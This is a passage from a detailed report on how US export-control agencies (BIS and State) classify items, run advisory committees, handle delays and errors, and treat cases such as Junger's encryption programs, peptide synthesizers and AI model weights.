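BIS explained that it decides cases by assuming that the product of a sequence is functional unless the exporter has conclusive evidence that it isn't. The asker also submitted seven hypothetical orders, most with a proposed answer, and BIS responded to each. It agreed with much of what the asker proposed but rejected its suggested minimum size for one kind of sequence. In one hypothetical order, the customer might have been avoiding the license requirement. BIS advised the supplier to ask for a documented business reason and, without one,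 to decline the order or apply for a license.

Although BIS refused the definition that DNA suppliers might have preferred, they learned from this letter which facts matter, who has to prove them and how BIS would treat several difficult orders. But the request was dated 11 March 2022, and the reply took more than 18 months. The approach also suits suppliers better than customers. A supplier can apply the reasoning to each new order, but a scientist with a single unusual sequence may find that none of the seven examples resembles hers.

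### Special procedures for parts, AI models and encryption

One variation on the ordinary classification request in section 748.3 concerns parts, components, accessories and software. Many entries cover a part only if it is "specially designed" for listed equipment. If a company slightly alters the shape of an ordinary part to fit a controlled machine, without changing the part's performance, it can ask BIS to confirm that the changes are too minor to make the part "specially designed". The company must describe every change in form and fit and explain why each is insignificant. Commerce, State and Defense review the request together, and all three must agree before BIS can confirm. If they don't agree, the part remains controlled and BIS tells the company where on the list it belongs.

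#### AI models

Another variation concerned AI models. In January 2025, Commerce's AI Diffusion Rule created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of certain models, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it responds. Paragraph (f) of section 748.3 let a developer ask BIS to confirm that a model was outside the entry because it had taken relatively little computation to train.

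BIS would compare a model with published ones, whose weights anyone could obtain. The threshold was the number of computing operations someone would need to train a model as capable as the most advanced published model, judged by an average of widely used benchmarks. The entry did not cover models trained with fewer operations. The threshold would presumably rise as better models were published, so a model controlled one year might be free of controls the next.

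Developers had little time to use the procedure. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) noted that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not completed the steps to remove it. Paragraph (f) was still in BIS's copy of the regulations in July 2026.

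BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, as part of a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule had created entry 4E091, so paragraph (f) presumably no longer applies to any entry. The new rule is interim, however, and comments close on 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

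Paragraph (f) was for developers who wanted to know whether exporting a model's weights required a license. It did not affect which questions the model would answer, so a biologist could not have used it to contest an AI system's refusal.

#### Encryption and the 30-day default

Encryption is the only field in which these procedures let an exporter proceed if BIS does not answer. Under section 740.17 of the EAR, the exporter of certain encryption items may start exporting them 30 days after filing a classification request. The permission comes from a license exception, which is a standing authorization to export without an individual license under stated conditions, so it does not cover every destination or customer.

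BIS sends these requests to a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters. The government has a month to spot a problem before exports begin. Delay hurts the government here, because officials who do nothing lose the chance to object in advance, whereas in an ordinary classification it hurts the applicant, who must either wait or take a risk. The exporter still has to file a full technical description, so BIS learns about the product even when it makes no decision.

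### Peter Junger's programs and textbook chapter

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, asked Commerce to classify encryption software before it became much easier to export. He taught a course on computers and the law, and in May 1993 he wrote a short encryption program for his students. According to a draft of his legal complaint on EFF's website, he repeatedly contacted Commerce, State and the National Security Agency from about 7 May to find out whether export rules covered the program, but received no clear answer. ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* adds that he worried he might not be allowed to admit foreign students to the class.

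Junger had already sued when he tried the formal procedure. On 12 June 1997 he filed three applications with the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, for encryption programs and other items, including the first chapter of his textbook. The bureau answered 22 days later, on 4 July. It placed four of his five programs under 5D002, the entry for encryption software, so he needed a license to post them on his website. It also ruled that he could export the printed chapter without a license, because the EAR did not cover encryption code in print.

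The two answers followed from a general rule that treated the same code differently in print and in electronic form. A foreign reader could buy a book of encryption code and type it into a computer, but the author needed a license to send her the file. The government reasoned that a file can be used immediately, whereas a printed page only describes what the program does.

Junger could export his whole chapter without a license, both on paper and electronically. In its first answer, the bureau had warned him that an electronic copy would need a license if it contained 5D002 software. He wrote again on 18 July to ask about the programs in the chapter, which were simple examples, and on 7 August the bureau replied that none of them was 5D002 software. This second exchange appears in a footnote to the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (1998),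 and readers who miss it may think that Commerce restricted the electronic version.

Commerce handled Junger's material better than State had handled Daniel Bernstein's. State had merged Bernstein's five requests and given one answer for his paper, his code and his instructions. Commerce classified Junger's programs individually, treated the chapter separately and cleared up the remaining doubt within three weeks of his letter. Junger also got dated, written answers through the formal procedure after years of fruitless inquiries. But he was suing the department at the time, so officials may have been more careful with him than with an ordinary applicant.

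The rulings clarified Junger's legal position but did not let him post his programs freely. He never applied for a license. He argued in court that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment, and in July 1998 Judge James Gwin ruled against him. Gwin openly disagreed with Judge Patel's view in the Bernstein case that source code is speech, like a recipe. He reasoned that source code performs the task it describes, whereas a recipe instructs a cook. He concluded that the government was regulating what the software did and had left people free to discuss encryption in print.

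The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed the district judge in *Junger v. Daley* on 4 April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that national security can outweigh that protection, but the government has to show that the harms are real and that its restrictions would reduce them.

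Commerce had meanwhile amended its encryption rules, so the appeals court sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new version. The appeals court did not decide whether the licensing rules were constitutional. It also did not review the four classifications, since Junger was challenging the rules themselves and not how Commerce had applied them to his programs.

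## Who supplies the technical judgment

Peter Junger got his answers from officials at the Commerce Department, and a biologist would too. Commerce also appoints technical advisory committees (TACs) of outside experts on the technologies it controls, but these committees advise on what the control list should say. Officials decide how the list applies to a particular person's item, even when that raises a difficult scientific question.

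### Officials decide individual requests

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has its own specialists in the Chemical and Biological Controls Division, which its rules name as the contact for questions about pathogens and toxins. When someone applies for an export license, BIS also seeks recommendations from the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, according to its fiscal 2023 report to Congress. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee of their officials and can then go to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which, despite its name, is made up of senior officials rather than outside experts.

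The technical advisory committees have a different job. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 730*, the rule that governs them, lets them advise on technical matters, the worldwide availability of a technology, proposed changes to controls, and licensing procedures for a "clearly defined grouping" of items. It limits each committee to the functions in its charter. The bureau's *Materials and Equipment Technical Advisory Committee Charter* adds advice on revising the Commerce Control List and issuing regulations.

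Neither document gives a committee any role in a classification request, an advisory opinion or a license application, so a researcher who thinks an official has misunderstood the science has no right to have a committee review the answer.

BIS could still consult a committee member informally. The charter's list of subjects ends with "any other matters" related to export control policy, and the governing rule lets Commerce consult anyone about any export question. An official unsure about an unusual strain could call an expert but would not have to, and the applicant might never learn of the call.

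### How the committees work

The Secretary of Commerce appoints the committee members, who must be US citizens and may serve no more than four consecutive years. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page, they receive no pay, meet about four times a year and must keep their internal deliberations confidential. Most of the outside members come from companies, and Commerce tries to balance large and small firms. The Bureau's *Technical Advisory Committees; Notice of Recruitment of Members* also lists academia as a source of members.

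Under the governing rule, producers of controlled items can also ask Commerce to set up a committee. Commerce must do so if the items are hard to evaluate and a "substantial segment" of the industry wants one. Either 30 percent of US producers or a group of three or more that accounts for 30 percent of production by value counts as a substantial segment. University biologists with no products to sell would have trouble meeting a test of this kind.

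The rule dates from 1996 and cites a 1979 export statute. Congress repealed most of that statute in 2018 but kept its regulations in force, and the Export Control Reform Act now authorizes the committees. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs outside panels across the government, sets further requirements for public access and records. A charter lasts two years, and Commerce may extend or end a committee only after consulting it.

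Anyone may send a committee a written statement before or after a meeting, or ask to speak on an agenda item if time allows. A biologist could use either to argue that a threshold on the list is too low, or that a control disrupts ordinary collaboration, but she could not get a ruling on her own strain this way. She would also have to be careful with unpublished results. For the Materials and Equipment committee's June 2025 meeting, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) warned that it would make all submissions public. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let people submit confidential business information to the Emerging Technology committee for its closed session.

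### The Materials and Equipment committee

Until 2026 the committee closest to biology was the Materials and Equipment Technical Advisory Committee (METAC). It covered materials and equipment with nuclear, missile, chemical or biological end uses, among others, and advised on how dual-use controls might affect research. Commerce put its running costs at $44,394 a year, including about a third of one employee's time.

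In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's page for its Materials and Equipment Technical Advisory Committee (METAC) listed 11 members, although the 2023 charter allowed up to 35. Several worked in biology or biosecurity. James Diggans led policy and biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA. Rocco Casagrande worked on health security at the consulting firm Deloitte, and Douglas Friedman ran BioMADE, an organization that promotes manufacturing with living cells. Other members came from machine-tool, chemical and electronics companies. Five of the 11 were lawyers or worked in trade or compliance.

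None was listed with a university. The page gave only employers and job titles, so some members may have had research training that it didn't show. But the committee apparently had no working academic microbiologist, and nobody from a university export office or a public culture collection. A committee that advises on how controls affect research would have benefited from people in those jobs, who would know how often a laboratory mails strains abroad, or what happens when a foreign student joins a project halfway through.

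### Industry knowledge and industry interests

Companies hold much of the information that a good export control depends on. To set a threshold for a laboratory instrument, officials need to know what current models can do, what the next models will do and whether foreign firms sell an equivalent. A manufacturer's engineer can often answer these questions better than a professor who uses one model. Without the answers, officials may set a threshold that burdens American exporters while a weapons program buys the instrument elsewhere.

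But the members' employers also have money at stake. Commerce's wording of the entry for genetic elements, for example, can determine which of Twist Bioscience's foreign orders need a license. This isn't evidence that the company's employee gave self-serving advice, and his job there taught him things about DNA orders that few academics know.

Under the charter, members from outside government serve "in a representative capacity", which means that they speak for an interest. They are not special government employees, a category of temporary officials subject to federal conflict-of-interest laws. This arrangement can work if every affected group has a representative, but the April 2026 roster had several members representing companies and none representing universities.

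Companies and universities often want the same thing, such as a narrower control or a clearer definition. The greater risk for a researcher is probably that nobody raises her problem. A company has less reason to spend its limited time with officials on publication rules or the exchange of strains between academic laboratories.

Confidentiality makes either problem hard to detect from outside. If BIS adopts a company's suggestion, the public may not learn who made it or whether another member objected. The committees have no power to make decisions, though, and officials can discount their advice.

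BIS can also consult academics without appointing them to a committee. In February 2023 it held a conference with industry and academia on brain-computer interfaces, and it later concluded that the technology did not warrant new controls at that time.

### How the peptide synthesizer became a controlled item

An automated peptide synthesizer joins amino acids into chains called peptides, which researchers use for purposes that include the search for new drugs. Proteins are longer chains of amino acids, and some toxins are peptides or proteins. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on emerging technologies in general in 2018, then asked specifically about these machines in September 2022, in the Federal Register's *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Section 1758 Technology Export Controls*. Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary responsible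 for export controls, said that automation had made it easier to produce toxins the government already controlled, according to BIS.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received five comments. Several US companies feared that a control would damage American technological leadership and do little to limit the spread of biological weapons, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). BIS answered the main points in its April 2023 proposed rule, *Section 1758 Technology Export Controls on Instruments for the Automated Chemical Synthesis* (2023).

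| What commenters argued | How BIS replied |
|---|---|
| With minor exceptions, the machines are not a viable way to make toxins, and could not make enough to pose a significant threat. | It agreed that the machines were limited to shorter toxins but considered the possible quantities dangerous. |
| People can make the same toxins by hand, and the major suppliers of the ingredients are abroad. | It would keep studying possible controls on the ingredients. |
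| Faster synthesis is mainly useful for drug research. | It agreed about the benefits but noted that a weapons program could use the same features. |
| The United States should not act alone, because customers would buy from Europe. One commenter wanted free use for academia. | It would work with other governments but could act alone if necessary. |
| Most large-scale production is manual. | This might be true, but it was no reason to stop the proposal. |

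The commenters supplied useful technical facts, and BIS accepted several of them, but it did not drop the control or offer the academic exemption. It expected universities to need deemed export licenses before giving some foreign students and faculty access to the related technology. BIS estimated that the rule would lead to about 40 license applications a year in total.

The proposed control covered automated machines that could make a continuous chain of more than 75 amino acids and produce 100 milligrams of peptide, at 75 percent purity or better, in a single run. BIS received no public comments on these figures by its deadline of 22 May 2023.

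The final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024), took effect on 23 December 2024 with a different test. It dropped the conditions on chain length and purity, and covers automated machines that can make at least one millimole of peptide using the largest reaction vessels that fit the machine. A millimole is a measure of the number of molecules rather than their weight.

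Public comment on the proposal cannot explain this change, because the proposal received none. BIS attributed the new control to a 2024 Australia Group consensus, but its summary of that decision gave no reason for replacing the earlier thresholds. BIS did say that it had published both earlier notices to inform the group's work, so the five comments from 2022 may have influenced the American position in the negotiations.

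The outcome partly matches what the commenters wanted, because BIS adopted the control together with other governments. Their comments may not have been the reason, since the 2018 export statute already required Commerce to seek controls that other countries would share.

The influence of the advisory committees is even harder to trace. BIS's history of the rule covers the public notices and the Australia Group but mentions no technical advisory committee. METAC members may have discussed the machines in a closed session. If they did, a biologist reading the two rules would not learn what they said or whether their advice changed anything.

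### Restrictions on public sessions since 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security postponed or canceled five of the six committee meetings it had scheduled for January to March 2025, according to its *TAC Meeting Schedule*. METAC's March meeting moved to April. The committees then met fairly regularly until September, but by August members of the public could hardly take part.

That September, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* reported that the public sessions of the last five meetings had each lasted less than a minute, one of them only 36 seconds, with every outside line muted. Such sessions had run for hours as recently as June. BIS's calendar suggests that METAC's 7 August meeting was among the five. BIS had told some members that it planned to limit most public sessions to 15 minutes and hold them only online,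 and that officials would need senior leaders' approval to give updates.

BIS gave no public reason, and its spokesperson did not respond to the publication's questions. Industry observers and officials traced the shift to a June committee meeting where a BIS employee told the audience about a forthcoming rule on subsidiaries of restricted companies. The head of BIS had also told staff in March to limit their conversations with companies. Wanting to prevent early disclosures would be consistent with both events, but it doesn't explain why the public could not speak.

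Several former officials doubted that muting the public complied with the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Matthew Borman, who had worked at BIS for more than three decades, said the open sessions brought in views from people outside the committees and let companies ask BIS compliance questions. Felice Laird, a trade consultant who had spoken at meetings, was less sure of their value, because senior leaders rarely attended and BIS had never responded to her comments. The sessions may have been most useful as an informal way to reach the staff who write and apply the rules.

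Other informal contact was shrinking too. In January 2026, Timura and Toussaint wrote in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that longtime officials had left BIS with their expertise and that the agency had restricted staff communication with industry. The two lawyers also thought the new leaders might be more open to suggestions for changing the rules. That could help a trade association with a proposal, but someone who needs a ruling depends on the remaining staff's experience.

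The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) canceled all seven committee meetings scheduled between 16 October and 9 December 2025, including two of METAC's, according to an earlier version of its *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page. Federal funding had lapsed on 1 October, and Thompson Hine SmarTrade (2025) reported that the lapse had sharply reduced export licensing work. The lapse probably explains the October cancellations, but the shutdown had ended before the date set for the December meeting.

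For the Emerging Technology committee's meeting on 2 June 2026, BIS scheduled 15 minutes of open session and about six and a half hours of closed session. This time it gave legal grounds for the closed session, saying that members might discuss trade secrets and that early disclosure could frustrate planned changes to the controls.

At the end of May 2026, BIS still listed six committees. By late November it listed only two, the Emerging Technology committee and a new one on deregulation and simplification, and no upcoming meetings. METAC was no longer listed. Its charter, filed on 19 October 2023, was due to expire after two years unless Commerce renewed it. But in September 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* page still included METAC without marking it as terminated, so its legal status is unclear. The new committee may take up some of METAC's work on regulations,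 but in August BIS's *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)* page had only the words "Coming soon" in place of a description and members' names.

For biologists, that leaves mainly the Emerging Technology committee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026), renewed in August, allows up to 50 members and lists biotechnology and academic research among the expertise it seeks. But members must sign a nondisclosure agreement and hold a top-secret-level clearance, whereas METAC's charter required them only to qualify for the "Secret" level. Candidates may join unclassified work while waiting for clearance, but many university scientists would hesitate to go through such vetting for an unpaid post. The 2018 statute also exempts this committee from several federal rules on open meetings and public records,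 so outsiders have less right to see its work than they had with METAC.

A bill that Representative Michael McCaul introduced in April 2026 would address the membership problem. The *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) would require a committee on biotechnologies and divide the seats on every committee equally among national security experts, industry specialists and academics. A proposed amendment in June repeated the committee provisions (House of Representatives, 2026). The committees would still only advise, and officials would still decide each researcher's request.

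## How long answers take and how often they have been wrong

Commerce and State have often taken longer over rulings than their rules allow. The most thorough evidence is in *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, which covers 12,457 classification requests that Commerce completed in fiscal years 1998 to 2001 and 802 commodity jurisdiction determinations that State made between October 1997 and May 2001. The more recent figures come from Commerce and are worse.

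| Request | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity jurisdiction determination | No binding deadline for a final answer; at most 95 days under 1996 guidance | Median 118 days (October 1997 to May 2001) |
| Classification request | 14 calendar days | Median 39 days (fiscal 1998 to 2001); average 201 days (fiscal 2023) |
| Advisory opinion | 30 calendar days | One case: more than 18 months for the 2023 opinion on the word "gene" |
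| Export license, for comparison | 90 days | Average 38 days (fiscal 2023); average 62 days (calendar 2025) |

A license is a different decision from a ruling, since officials also consider the recipient and the use.

The 95-day limit for State comes from guidance by the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President. State took longer than that in 62 percent of its determinations, and a quarter took twice as long. Using 95 days for every case was lenient because, according to GAO, that was the limit for cases a department had taken to higher officials, and State was supposed to decide the rest in less than 65. The median also leaves out requests State had not yet decided, including 33 about space-related items. Most of those had been open since 1999, and State had put them on hold while the government argued over who should control the items.

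Commerce met its 14-day deadline for only 13 percent of classification requests.

### Classification times since 2020

The averages for four recent years are far above the 14-day limit. The 2020 and 2021 averages appear in *export enforcement measures see big jump*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) report. The later two come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2022* and its report for the following year.

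| Fiscal year | Classification requests completed | Average days | Average days for a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,128 | 52 | 23 |
| 2021 | 3,317 | 59.8 | 26 |
| 2022 | 3,319 | 141 | 37 |
| 2023 | 3,700 | 201 | 38 |

A few very slow cases can pull an average well above the median, so requests may have taken about as long in 2020, when the average was 52 days, as in 1998 to 2001, when the median was 39 days. The average then more than doubled between fiscal 2021 and 2022, although BIS completed almost the same number of requests in both years.

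BIS may have been clearing out old cases. Finishing requests that have waited for years raises the average time for completed requests, so an office can appear to be slowing down while it is reducing its backlog. The wording is slight evidence of this, since BIS "processed" its requests in 2022 but "closed out" those of 2023, when it also completed 381 more.

Old cases probably don't account for the whole rise. If 3,319 of the requests closed in 2023 had taken 141 days on average, as in the year before, the other 381 would have had to average about 724 days. BIS also didn't complete more requests in 2022, when the average first jumped. Officials could have been working through older requests that year at the expense of new ones, but only if a backlog had already formed. Clearing old requests may well have inflated the 2023 average, on top of a real slowdown.

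Encryption requests could also distort the average. They made up 1,100 of the 3,700 requests in 2023, and BIS may feel less pressure to answer them quickly because many encryption exporters can go ahead after 30 days without an answer. BIS doesn't report the two groups separately, but if it had answered all the other requests in exactly 14 days, the encryption requests would have had to average about 643 days to produce the overall figure. A scientist asking about a strain or an instrument was therefore very likely to wait well past the deadline too, though the average doesn't show how long.

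If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was clearing old cases, the average time for classifications should have fallen afterwards. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average time for licenses but not for classifications, so we can't check this there. The statute behind these reports, in FindLaw's copy, calls for a description of "licensing processing times", which BIS can supply without mentioning classifications.

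According to that report, licenses took 60 days on average in calendar 2024 and 62 in 2025, even though BIS processed only about 30,500 applications in 2025, down from 37,943 in fiscal 2023. BIS considers this quick, since the limit is 90 days and a government shutdown took up 43 days of 2025. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that respondents' average times were far above the 38 days BIS reported for fiscal 2023. The sample leans heavily toward semiconductor-related exports, so its results may have little bearing on biology.

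### How many requests are waiting

The averages also allow a rough estimate of the backlog. If requests arrive and leave at the same steady rate, the number open at any time equals the number arriving in a year multiplied by the average wait in years. For 3,700 requests a year, that gives:

- at 201 days, 3,700 × 201 ÷ 365, or about 2,040 open requests;
- at 14 days, 3,700 × 14 ÷ 365, or about 140.

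The same calculation for fiscal 2020 gives about 450. These numbers are approximate because BIS reports how many requests it completes, not how many arrive, and because the wait was rising, so the system was not in a steady state.

In this model, an office with a 201-day wait finishes about ten requests a day, the same as one with a 14-day wait, but has some 1,900 more unfinished cases. BIS could therefore meet its 14-day deadline without permanently adding staff. If it completed a quarter more requests than arrived, it would clear the excess in about two years and could then meet the deadline with its original capacity. In practice, faster answers would probably attract more requests. Officials from two companies told GAO that delays at State had made them reluctant to ask again.

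### Why officials answered late

Commerce officials gave GAO several reasons for their delays. They were short of staff, and the people who classified items also had to help with enforcement cases. They handled licenses first because companies needed them to fill orders. They also blamed applicants for leaving out technical specifications, and estimated that about 80 percent of requests needed extra research.

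Low priority was probably a major reason classification requests took so long. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* says that license applications BIS handled without consulting other agencies took an average of 12 days in fiscal 2001. Classification requests took a median of 39 days over four years, and BIS handled nearly all of those by itself too, so consultation can't explain the difference.

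License applications also have a stricter timetable than classification requests. According to CSIS, other agencies have 30 days to make a recommendation on an application, disagreements go up to a committee, and the clock stops only in a few specified circumstances, such as while the applicant is answering a question. Classification requests have no similar process for moving them forward when they are late.

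Around 2002 Commerce began putting classification requests on hold while it waited for missing information, so that its figures would show only its own working time. If it still counts this way, applicants wait longer than the published averages.

At State, much of the delay came from the departments it consulted. They had 45 days to advise, but Commerce took a median of 81 days and Defense 69. Officials at both admitted that commodity jurisdiction requests were a low priority, and Defense had one person administering them. When both departments gave advice, they disagreed in 35 percent of cases, and State then took a median of 51 more days.

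Commerce objected that such figures could count days when State had the file as Commerce's. In one case, its database showed 126 days, 24 at Commerce and 102 at State. GAO replied that it had relied on State's data and counted only the days until Commerce's first recommendation.

State could also hurry the other departments along by issuing an initial determination, but it rarely did so on time. Under the 1996 guidance, it was supposed to issue one by day 55, even if Commerce and Defense had not replied. The determination became final unless one of them objected within five days. Officials at both departments said a case became a priority once they received an initial determination. But State preferred to wait for their advice, partly out of deference to Defense on national security. Most of the files the auditors reviewed had no record of an initial determination, and in the rest State had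 taken more than 75 days to issue one.

The departments already knew about all of this. In 2001, Commerce's inspector general had criticized slow handling of classification requests. In March of that year, State assigned one more full-time officer to commodity jurisdiction requests, as its own inspector general had recommended.

### Money and staff since then

According to GAO, BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Most of the new money went to work other than answering these requests. About 60 percent of the funding increase came in fiscal 2022 and 2023, when classification times also rose sharply. BIS spent that money mainly on controls against Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and on a new office for the security of communications technology supply chains.

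Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, complained in 2024 that the budget for core export control work had been essentially flat since 2010 after adjusting for inflation, according to Nextgov's *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload* (2024). This is consistent with the auditors' finding if the auditors counted the whole bureau, including the new office, and did not adjust for inflation.

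BIS has no long-term workforce plan, which its officials blamed on "volatility in the fiscal environment", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). Because it plans a year at a time, the bureau will have trouble seeing a backlog coming. The officials also gave GAO's auditors no documents or analysis showing how they decided how many positions to request from Congress each year.

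The fiscal 2025 report describes a "major ramp-up" of enforcement staff in 2026 but no similar increase in the staff who classify items. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before, so a scientist with an easy question can still get informal help.

### When waiting amounts to a prohibition

A slow answer does the most harm when the applicant has to treat her item as controlled in the meantime. One company told GAO that it could not compete for a significant contract in China while it waited more than a year for State to rule. State finally decided that the item fell under Commerce's jurisdiction, as it did in 36 percent of the cases it resolved in the period. Applicants in those cases who had followed State's stricter rules while waiting had done so unnecessarily.

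The uncertainty also led to unequal treatment. While the 33 space-related requests were on hold, four companies told the auditors they were exporting through State, and a fifth was exporting through Commerce on that department's advice. Neither department had given written instructions on what to do in the meantime.

The best-known case of delay began in May 2013, when Defense Distributed, a Texas organization, posted designs for a 3D-printed plastic pistol. Within days, the State Department wrote to ask that Defense Distributed remove the files and treat them as controlled until it received commodity jurisdiction determinations. The organization took the files down and submitted ten requests in June. The department answered about two years later, in June 2015, a month after the organization had sued. It ruled that the pistol files were technical data under the ITAR.

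For those two years, Defense Distributed had no ruling to challenge, but it risked severe penalties if it put the files back online. The delay worked as a publication ban that no official had to justify. The case is unusual because State stepped in before anyone asked for a ruling, and because the files were plainly for weapons. But a researcher who holds back a paper or a strain while State considers her request is in a similar position.

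### How often the answers were wrong

The auditors also looked for items that Commerce had classified even though State controlled them. The 1996 guidance told Commerce to consult State and Defense about items designed or modified for military use, or derived from such items. Commerce consulted them on only 40 of the 12,457 requests. The departments agreed that 12 of the 40 involved items under State's control and 9 involved items under Commerce's. Another 18 needed a commodity jurisdiction review, and the company withdrew the last one. Commerce had presumably picked out the most doubtful requests, so these proportions can't be applied to the other 12,417.

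GAO identified 253 more requests that seemed to meet the criteria for consultation. Commerce returned 212 of them without a classification and told the companies that State controlled the item or should review it. It classified the other 41, mostly in categories that appear on both departments' lists.

Commerce rejected these findings as "fundamentally flawed". Matthew Borman, then a deputy assistant secretary, pointed out that Commerce could not have misclassified 212 items it had never classified. He maintained that Commerce had classified the others correctly, and that two of them were duplicates. In its detailed comments, the department gave a biological example, a request about aflatoxin. The Commerce Control List named aflatoxin in 1C351, and all three departments had agreed on the list's technical parameters, so Commerce saw nothing in doubt.

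GAO replied that it had never said all 253 classifications were wrong, only that Commerce ran a greater risk of error when it didn't consult. It also argued that some entries on Commerce's list had the same parameters as entries on State's, or no parameters specific enough to distinguish them. That is a fair reply about night vision equipment, but it doesn't address aflatoxin, where Commerce had the better argument. A ruling made without State is less risky for a biologist whose toxin is named on Commerce's list than for one who has altered a listed organism.

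The evidence of actual errors comes from a few other cases:

- Commerce classified a company's equipment for analyzing missile flight test data. Defense questioned this when the company applied for licenses, and the company agreed to go to State in future.
- Two companies received Commerce classifications for items containing night vision technology, and Defense again objected at the license stage. Commerce returned one application because State might control the item. State was still reviewing the other item when the auditors reported.
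- A company received a classification that let it export explosive detection devices to most destinations without a license. A competitor that had been getting State licenses for the same devices told State, which then ruled that they were under its control.

State issued a determination that contradicted Commerce's classification only in the last of these cases. Even there Commerce had a defense, since other agencies had approved the relevant entry on Commerce's list and nobody had changed the Munitions List to match. The auditors didn't evaluate whether State's determinations were correct. The classifications they called "improper" were largely ones that State or Defense disputed, although State has the legal authority to decide. The auditors also withheld the details of these cases from Commerce to protect company information, so Commerce could not answer fully.

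Commerce calculated that the disputed classifications were less than a third of one percent of all requests. That figure is not an error rate, because many mistakes would never have come to light. About two-thirds of the classifications were for items that generally needed no license for most destinations. An exporter who received such an answer could ship without applying for a license, and no other department would see the item. The error over explosive detectors surfaced only because a competitor was losing business.

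A single mistake can also be serious. Before the 1996 guidance, Commerce issued a classification for missile technology that State controlled, and the technology went to China. A congressional inquiry concluded that this harmed national security.

The study looked for items that Commerce had controlled too loosely. It did not count the opposite mistake, in which officials classify a harmless item too strictly, as State did with Daniel Bernstein's paper. This mistake would hurt researchers more, and it is harder to discover because a university that receives an overly strict classification may just apply for licenses it doesn't need or drop the collaboration.

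More consultation might catch some mistakes of both kinds, but Commerce warned that it would make the process much longer. State consulted routinely and its median time was three times as long as Commerce's, which supports the warning.

The auditors' recommendations had little effect on this problem. According to GAO's web page for *Export Controls* (2002), the departments carried out three of the eleven recommendations, all three about assessing or adding staff. Commerce never revised its criteria for consulting State and Defense, and the departments never updated the 1996 guidance. State added no staff in response, although it was still missing its time limits when the auditors closed the recommendation.

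## How far rulings bind, what is published and how they are challenged

A researcher may wait months for a ruling, but none of the three kinds gives her permission to export. Even a commodity jurisdiction determination, the closest to a final answer, only identifies which department licenses the item, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains. Commerce's two kinds of ruling settle less, and the public rarely sees them.

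| | CJ determination (State) | Classification (Commerce) | Advisory opinion (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it settles | Whether the item is on the Munitions List | Which ECCN describes the item, or that none does, assuming the EAR apply | How BIS reads a provision, or whether a planned transaction needs a license and is likely to get one |
| Whom it binds | Commerce as well as State, because State has the final say on jurisdiction | Only BIS can assign an ECCN, but State can still claim the item | No other department; BIS itself may still refuse the license |
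| What it leaves open | The ECCN, if the item falls to Commerce; whether a license will follow | Jurisdiction; the destination, the recipient and the use | Jurisdiction; the license decision itself |
| What the public sees | Generally the item's name, a description and the result | Nothing, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds release to be in the national interest | The opinions BIS selects, some with identifying details removed |
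| How to appeal | To a Deputy Assistant Secretary, who must answer within 30 days, then to an Assistant Secretary | Probably to the Under Secretary, within 45 days | The same route, on weaker ground |

### Why a Commerce classification does not settle jurisdiction

BIS can classify an item that turns out to be under the State Department's control. BIS's *The Jurisdictional Scope of Commodity Classification Determinations and Advisory Opinions* (2010), a rule that amended section 748.3, explains that the ITAR have a procedure for deciding which department controls an item, while the EAR give BIS no such authority. BIS called this a longstanding principle and applied it to rulings it had already issued. It also began adding a reminder to every classification that the ECCN applies only if the item is subject to the EAR.

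The limit also applies in the other direction, because only Commerce can assign an ECCN. If State tells a biologist that her altered strain is not on the Munitions List, she still has no official classification for it and may need a second ruling from Commerce. Based on State's median wait around 2000 and Commerce's average in fiscal 2023, the two rulings together could take more than ten months.

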